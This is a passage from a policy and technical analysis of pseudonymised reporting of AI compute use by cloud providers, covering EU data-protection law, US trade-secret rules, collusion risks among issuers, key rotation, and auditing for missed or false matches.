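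In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on how the law treats such codes. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their comments.

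The EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the original holder knows when it collects the data. The case arose under the data rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same words as the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

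A cloud provider knows who its customers are, so a report about an individual would be personal data when the provider holds it, and the provider would have to tell the customer that the regulator receives reports. If the regulator could lawfully order the provider to name the person behind a pseudonym, it would probably have a reasonable means of identifying that person, and the GDPR would apply to the regulator's file as well. The GDPR would also be more likely to apply to that file if only a few people could be behind the pseudonym.

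Official guidance is unfinished. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, before the judgment. Under the draft, an organisation should define who must be unable to attribute the data to a person, which in a compute scheme would include the regulator's staff and other providers. A year later, the board was still collecting views on how to reflect the judgment, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation*. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from July, states that the same data may be anonymous for one holder and not for another.

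The European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the definition of personal data, so that information would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A converter could then treat its entries as non-personal even if it forwarded them to a regulator that could recover the names. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the EDPS objected in February that the wording went further than the court had.

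On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed to keep the existing definition. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council would instead add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal, in line with the judgment. This is a negotiating position, not law. Talks with the European Parliament would start only after the Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

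### Trade secrets in the hands of US agencies

For corporate customers, trade-secret law matters more than data-protection law. In the United States, anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. FLOP figures would probably count as confidential if the reporting rules contained such an assurance.

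The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their job. A 1987 executive order also generally requires agencies to notify the company that submitted confidential information before releasing it. In a compute scheme that company is the provider, so the customer would hear of a request only if the provider passed on the notice.

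Pseudonyms create a particular risk because the Act requires agencies to release any part of a record they can reasonably separate from the exempt part. An official might conclude that entries without names harm nobody and release them, and a competitor could then identify the customer from the suppliers and dates. Exemption 4 also does not allow an agency to withhold information from Congress, and a court can order disclosure in a lawsuit. Congress could reduce the risk if the law that creates the reports also prohibited disclosing the records, even with the pseudonyms removed.

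### Whether the protection is worth having

Linking providers' records reveals a customer's total compute use across them, which no single provider knew before. Egan and Heim argued that oversight through cloud companies requires no privacy trade-off, because each provider already knows how much compute its customers use, but this holds only for a single provider's records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, saw an advantage in rules for frontier AI affecting only a small set of key customers, but a smaller set also makes each pseudonym easier to match to a customer.

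A pseudonym probably gives OpenAI or Anthropic little protection. An informed official could recognise either company from the size of its record, and both would usually pass the threshold at a single provider anyway. Promising them anonymity would mislead them, and officials who believed the promise might guard the file less carefully than they would a list of names.

The case for pseudonyms is stronger for customers between the reporting floor and the threshold, who may number in the hundreds and attract little press coverage. A thief who stole a list of names would learn about all of them at once. With pseudonyms, the thief would have to investigate each record separately and would sometimes get the wrong company. Pseudonyms also prevent officials from looking up a company by name out of curiosity or for political reasons. Most of these customers have done nothing that requires the government's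 attention, so protecting them is reasonable even if the protection is imperfect.

A regulator can accept the remaining exposure if it protects the linked file as strictly as a file with names, keeps exact amounts and dates only as long as it needs them, and limits routine checks to whether a customer's total crosses the threshold. Where lawmakers set the threshold also affects how hard customers are to identify. If it stays at 10^26 FLOP, more companies will come near it and each pseudonym could belong to any of them, but if lawmakers raise the threshold and the reporting floor to keep pace with the largest models, the group will stay small and its members will be easier to identify.

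## Who must be trusted, and how to test the scheme

Careful storage protects customers only as long as the parties to the scheme don't collude by combining what they know in ways the scheme doesn't allow. The damage from collusion depends on the scheme's design.

We assume that providers know their customers' names in every design compared below. In both OPRF designs, all providers get the same pseudonym for a customer. Where three issuers split the key, any two can answer a request. The scope tags on credentials change each period but are the same at every provider. In the PSI design, only the regulator sees the result.

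| Who combines knowledge | OPRF, one issuer | OPRF, split key | Converter | Blind-signed credential | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer or converter alone | Request counts; any company's pseudonym | Request counts | Report counts; any company's pseudonym at any provider | Which companies hold credentials | No such party |
| One provider alone | Pseudonyms of its customers and of companies it guesses | Same as with one issuer | Its own pseudonyms, which appear nowhere else | Its customers' tags | Length of the other lists |
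| Regulator alone | Linked totals without names | Linked totals without names | Linked totals without names | Linked totals without names | Linked totals without names |
| Issuer or converter with a provider | The provider gets every company's pseudonym | Little more than the provider alone | The provider gets every company's pseudonyms | Nothing new | No such party |
| Issuer or converter with the regulator | Names behind all records | Nothing with one issuer, all names with two | Names behind all records | A list of companies to consider | No such party |
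| One provider with the regulator | Names of its customers, with their use everywhere; guesses about others | Same as with one issuer | Names of its customers, with their use everywhere, by matching FLOP figures | Names of its customers, with their use everywhere | Names of its customers, with their use everywhere, by matching FLOP figures |
| Two providers | Shared customers | Shared customers | Nothing from the pseudonyms | Shared customers | Nothing from the codes |

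The greatest danger is that the regulator colludes with a single issuer or converter, because together they can guess the name behind every record. Lehmann calls such guessing unavoidable once the same people have both the key and the pseudonyms. If the key is split, the regulator needs the help of two issuers, and with credentials the guessing fails.

The OPRF has a further weakness when a provider works with the regulator, because the provider learns which pseudonym belongs to which customer, as Lehmann warns. Her converter hides this link from the provider, although a provider can often recognise its own entries by their FLOP figures.

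Giving each customer a different tag at each provider would stop two providers from linking customers by comparing tags, but the providers may still be able to link them in other ways. Pashalidis and Meyer, in *Linking Anonymous Transactions*, studied how cooperating organisations could link a user's pseudonyms in a credential system. In general, the attack requires finding every solution to a logical formula, which can take an impractical amount of computing, but they concluded that a typical case may be easy to solve.

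### One provider is enough to name a customer

In all five designs, a single provider can reveal the customer behind a whole set of linked reports, and no choice of cryptography prevents this. Provider A has checked the customer's identity and knows what it reported, so A can name the customer behind its own report. The regulator can then attach that name to every report linked to A's. In the example, if A names the customer behind its entry of 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the regulator also learns who used 3.5 × 10^25 at B and 4.5 × 10^25 at C, even if B and C have refused to name anyone.

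A customer's privacy depends on the least careful of its providers. If each provider has a 2 percent chance of disclosing a customer's name in a given year, and the chances are independent, a customer with three providers has a 5.9 percent chance of being exposed that year. The risk rises with the number of providers, so it is highest for the customers who split their work most widely, whom the scheme is meant to detect.

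A regulator can still limit how much identifying one customer reveals. If it learns only that the customer passed the threshold, the name can be tied to that fact but not to any amounts. If it waits to link reports until it has grounds for a match, the name can be tied only to the reports it has already matched.

### Court orders and shared owners

The same thing can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because a court can order A to name its customer, the issuer to compute the pseudonym of a named company, and the regulator to produce the matching records. Heim and colleagues note that cloud providers do not look at customers' data without permission unless they need to keep their clusters running or the law compels them. A customer's name is much easier to hand over than its data because it is on the contract.

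Keeping a server abroad is only a partial defence. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American cloud company to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The issuer's nationality and ownership therefore matter as well as the location of its servers.

Issuers that look independent may share an owner or a cloud host. Suppose three issuers each hold a share of the key, and any two shares are enough to rebuild it. If two of the issuers belong to the same parent company, that company can rebuild the key alone. Provider A could do the same if all three issuers ran their software on its cloud and its administrators could read the machines' memory. Several large cloud companies also develop AI models, so A may have a commercial reason to want its customers' records. Issuers should have to disclose their owners and hosting companies, and to replace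 one of the key holders when a merger brings two of them together.

Linking records and revealing identities are separate powers, and the rules should require separate approval for each. An official allowed to add up reports from providers A, B and C should not automatically be allowed to ask A for a customer's name. Whoever controls the key or the converter can link records, so the choice of issuer matters even if the power to reveal identities stays with the courts.

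### Choosing the issuer

A public agency outside the regulator's department, such as a statistics office, has no commercial interest in the records and can work under a law that forbids disclosure. But it belongs to the same state as the regulator, so a new law or change of leadership could end their separation, and the same courts can give orders to both. Public agencies have also lost sensitive files. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

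An industry body would probably be quicker to set up. Seferis and Fist suggest that cloud providers may be willing to exchange key information before any authority exists. Competitors can run a linking service under government supervision, as the stock exchanges that own the Consolidated Audit Trail do. However, A, B and C would own and pay for the industry body, so it would not be independent of them. If the body held the whole key, a provider with influence over its staff could get around the query limits. The body would also have no special protection from court orders.

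Several issuers in different countries are harder to compel, because a court in one country can usually reach only one share of the key. They are also harder to organise. Seferis and Fist see coordination between jurisdictions as the main obstacle to reporting large workloads, and a shared key would need some of the same agreements.

A split key can fail through loss as well as theft. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three shares to count the votes. One trustee lost his share, and the association had to void the election, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. According to Slashdot's *Cryptographers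 Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025), the association will require only two of the three shares in future.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each issuer has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its share and a separate 2 percent chance that someone steals it or forces the issuer to give it up.

| Arrangement | Chance that the service stops | Chance that an attacker gets the key |
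|---|---|---|
| One issuer | 2% | 2% |
| Three issuers, all needed | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Three issuers, any two needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Five issuers, any three needed | 0.008% | 0.008% |

These figures assume that the issuers fail independently. If one court has jurisdiction over two issuers, or all of them share a software flaw, the last two rows are much too optimistic.

Secure hardware, such as the tamper-resistant modules that the Dutch e-ID programme proposed, could reduce the need to trust an issuer's staff. It would not protect against a court order, because a judge can tell the operator to run an extra query. The hardware can also be flawed. In November 2017, Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards after researchers found that the chips generated weak keys. If three issuers bought the same module, one such flaw could expose every share.

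For a national scheme, the best choice is probably three issuers, any two of which can answer: a public agency outside the regulator's department, a domestic nonprofit or university, and a public body abroad. Each should use hardware from a different manufacturer. Providers can pay for the service but should not hold a share.

### Creating the key and enrolling providers

The three issuers should generate their shares together, so that the whole key never exists in one place. SecureDNA, the DNA-screening service that already runs an OPRF with a split key, does not do this. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* that one foundation generates the key before dividing it. The same foundation releases the software and creates the top-level certificates that identify the participants. Splitting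 the key protects SecureDNA against theft of one server's share, but users still have to trust the foundation.

Before creating the real key, the issuers can test their software against the OPRF specification by Davidson and colleagues, which lists sample keys and inputs with the correct outputs. The sample keys are public, so the issuers must never use them for real pseudonyms. After the issuers create the real key, the regulator publishes the public key, and each issuer stores a sealed backup of its share in a second location. The backup protects against losing the share, as in the cryptographers' mishap, but gives a thief a second place to steal it from.

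To enrol, a provider proves its identity and receives a certificate and a limit on its number of requests. The issuers must check the certificate at every request, because they cannot enforce the limit without knowing who is asking. Sherman and colleagues found that SecureDNA's key servers could not confirm which DNA supplier they were dealing with, so an attacker who met certain conditions could evade the limits. The proof of SecureDNA's encryption was sound, but it did not cover rate limits. SecureDNA has since adopted the authentication protocol that Sherman and colleagues proposed.

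### A trial on invented customers

The first trial should use only fictional customers. The regulator can invent a few hundred companies, give each a realistic identifier, and distribute their records among the providers with known errors. Some companies would change their names, some would rent through subsidiaries, and a few would have identifiers that differ by one character. Because the regulator knows which records belong to the same company, it can count missed and false matches. During the trial, it should also switch off one issuer to check that the other two can continue, and it should restore a share from its backup.

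Outside researchers should attack a copy of the system before it goes live. Sherman and colleagues did this with a local copy of SecureDNA. They found the written descriptions too vague to analyse, so they worked out the protocols partly from the source code. They then used software that searches for every essentially different way a protocol can run. People are bad at doing this search themselves. For example, a flaw in a well-known authentication protocol from 1978 went unnoticed until 1995, when a researcher found it with an analysis tool. A regulator can save reviewers much of the work by publishing an exact specification and a list of what each party must not learn.

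### Query logs

Once the scheme is live, each issuer records which provider made a request and when. It cannot record the company, because the request is blinded. The regulator logs each search, including the official who ran it, the reason and the records returned. If each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, and an outside body regularly receives the latest hash, nobody can delete a search without breaking the chain.

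Logs help auditors find abuse only if someone reads them. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that it relies partly on automatic alerts and on staff who respond to unusual behaviour, but the system's published description does not mention this. For compute, an alert might be triggered if A made 40 requests in a week instead of its usual two, but not if an employee tested one well-known developer a month.

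The logs also contain information about customers. A request from provider A on 3 March suggests that A gained a large customer that week, and a competitor could match that to a press release. Providers can avoid this by sending all their requests on one fixed day of each reporting period.

In a credential scheme, auditors need evidence that a valid credential backed each tag, but they don't need the customer's name. *Privacy-Preserving Auditing for Attribute-Based Credentials*, by Camenisch, Lehmann and colleagues, describes how the recipient of a credential can remove further details from its records before giving them to an outside auditor. A provider could check the customer's LEI when it accepted a tag, then leave it out of the audited record.

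### Replacing a key without breaking the links

If the issuers replace the key during a training run, the same customer appears to the regulator as two. Lehmann's method for converting pseudonyms also solves this problem, because it can translate a pseudonym from an old key to a new one without using the identifier.

In the earlier example, modulo 23, the key was 7 and the customer's pseudonym, before the final hash, was 4^7 = 8. The three issuers held the shares 10, 2 and 5. To replace the key:

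1. The issuers agree on a random factor, say 2.
2. Each multiplies its share by 2, modulo 11. The shares become 9, 4 and 10, and the key becomes 14 = 3.
3. The regulator raises every stored pseudonym to the power 2. The customer's 8 becomes 8^2 = 18.
4. Everyone destroys the factor and the old shares.

A provider that requests the customer's pseudonym under the new key gets 4^3 = 18, so new reports match the old ones.

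The procedure fails if the regulator has stored only the final output of Davidson and colleagues' protocol, because the last step is a hash that nobody can reverse. The regulator must therefore decide before launch to keep the value from the step before the hash. Otherwise, each provider has to compute a new pseudonym for every current customer and file it with the old one.

If the regulator only suspects that a thief has one share, the key can stay the same. The issuers draw a new random line that is 0 at x = 0, such as 4x, and add its values to their shares. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6. The first two still give the key, since 2 × 3 − 10 = −4 = 7, and no pseudonym changes. But a thief who stole the first issuer's old share, 10, and later steals the second issuer's new share, also 10, gets 2 × 10 − 10 = 10, which is the wrong key.

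### When the whole key leaks

An attacker with a leaked key can't identify anyone without also having a file of pseudonyms to test, so the right response depends on whether such a file has leaked too.

If the key has leaked but the regulator's file is still safe, the issuers stop answering requests, replace the key and have the regulator convert the file. The leaked key then can't be used to test names against the new pseudonyms. The conversion factor has to stay secret in this case, because anyone with the old key and the factor can compute the new key. If the file has leaked but the key has not, the issuers should convert the live file and destroy the old key, so that nobody can use it to test names against the stolen copy.

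If both the key and the reports have leaked, replacing the key protects only later reports. The attacker can name every customer in the leaked reports whose identifier is on a public list, so the regulator should notify those customers as if it had lost a list of their names. The regulator does not know who they are, so the providers have to pass on the notice.

With credentials, someone who steals the issuer's signing key cannot identify existing customers but can create false credentials and use them to obtain extra tags. The issuer must then cancel all its credentials and issue new ones, and customers should keep the same secrets so that their tags still match. PSI has no permanent key to replace.

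### Contesting a false match

Suppose customer Q uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP at provider A, and an employee at provider B accidentally records Q's LEI for another company, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP there. The regulator sees one customer at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and opens an inquiry, although Q has broken no rule and may never have heard of the other company.

The regulator should therefore treat a match as a reason to check, not as proof. It can send a notice through every provider in the match, and each provider then checks the identifier against the contract and the official register. In this case, B would find its mistake, withdraw the entry and file a corrected one. Any duties triggered by crossing the threshold should not apply until these checks are complete.

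Q also needs a way to object if B insists that the entry is right. Q can tell an independent reviewer which providers it used, and the reviewer compares that list with the linked entries. Q doesn't see the full record, because that would reveal where another company rents its compute and how much. The reviewer has to know Q's name but can keep it from the regulator. If B's contract is with somebody else, the reviewer orders a correction, which goes to every agency that received the original match.

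A customer's total can be wrong even when its identifier is correct. If Q's total includes compute that it resold to others, the regulator should check the sales and subtract the resold amount. An individual in the EU who rents compute can also use the GDPR's right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

### Reports that never arrive

No protocol in the comparison, including private set intersection, detects a report that a provider did not file or a wrong identifier in one that it did. Seferis and Fist's algorithm does not check for either. The scheme also misses compute from companies that do not take part. Sherman and colleagues describe the same gap in DNA screening, where a customer can use a laboratory that does not screen or buy a synthesis machine for less than $50,000.

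An auditor can look for omissions by comparing a provider's reports with its invoices and with the number of chips in its data centers. To test the whole process, the auditor sets up test companies with genuine identifiers, has each one rent from at least two providers, and checks whether the regulator links the reports. Only the auditor knows which companies are tests, and it removes them from the file afterwards.

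Finding every planted match is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the scheme misses a share *m* of matches, the chance that it finds all *n* test customers is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The highest miss rate still consistent with a perfect result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

| Test customers, all found | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
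| 300 | 1% |

If the scheme finds 59 of the 60 test customers, the upper limit rises to about 8 percent. These limits apply to the scheme as a whole. Sixty test customers with two providers each give 120 rentals, or 12 for each of ten providers. A provider that handles all 12 correctly could still get 22 percent of its reports wrong.

The tests are expensive because each test company must use enough compute at each provider to exceed the reporting floor of 10^24 FLOP. At 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, that takes about 714,000 H100-hours, which cost $1.4 million at $2 per hour. A test customer with two providers costs $2.9 million, and 60 of them cost about $170 million. Public research agencies could recover much of that by renting the compute through test companies and using it for work they had already planned.

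A few senior managers at each provider could test the scheme more cheaply by entering invented usage in the billing system without telling the staff who prepare the reports. This catches software faults and clerical errors, but it doesn't catch managers hiding a valued customer, because they know which entries are tests. An auditor could use invented usage for most tests and a few real rentals to check for concealment.

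Even the real rentals measure only how well the scheme links customers who give every provider the same identifier. Some test customers must also imitate evaders by using a different shell company at each provider or borrowing a credential from a friendly firm. The auditor should report those results separately, because a high success rate with honest customers would otherwise hide a low one with evaders.
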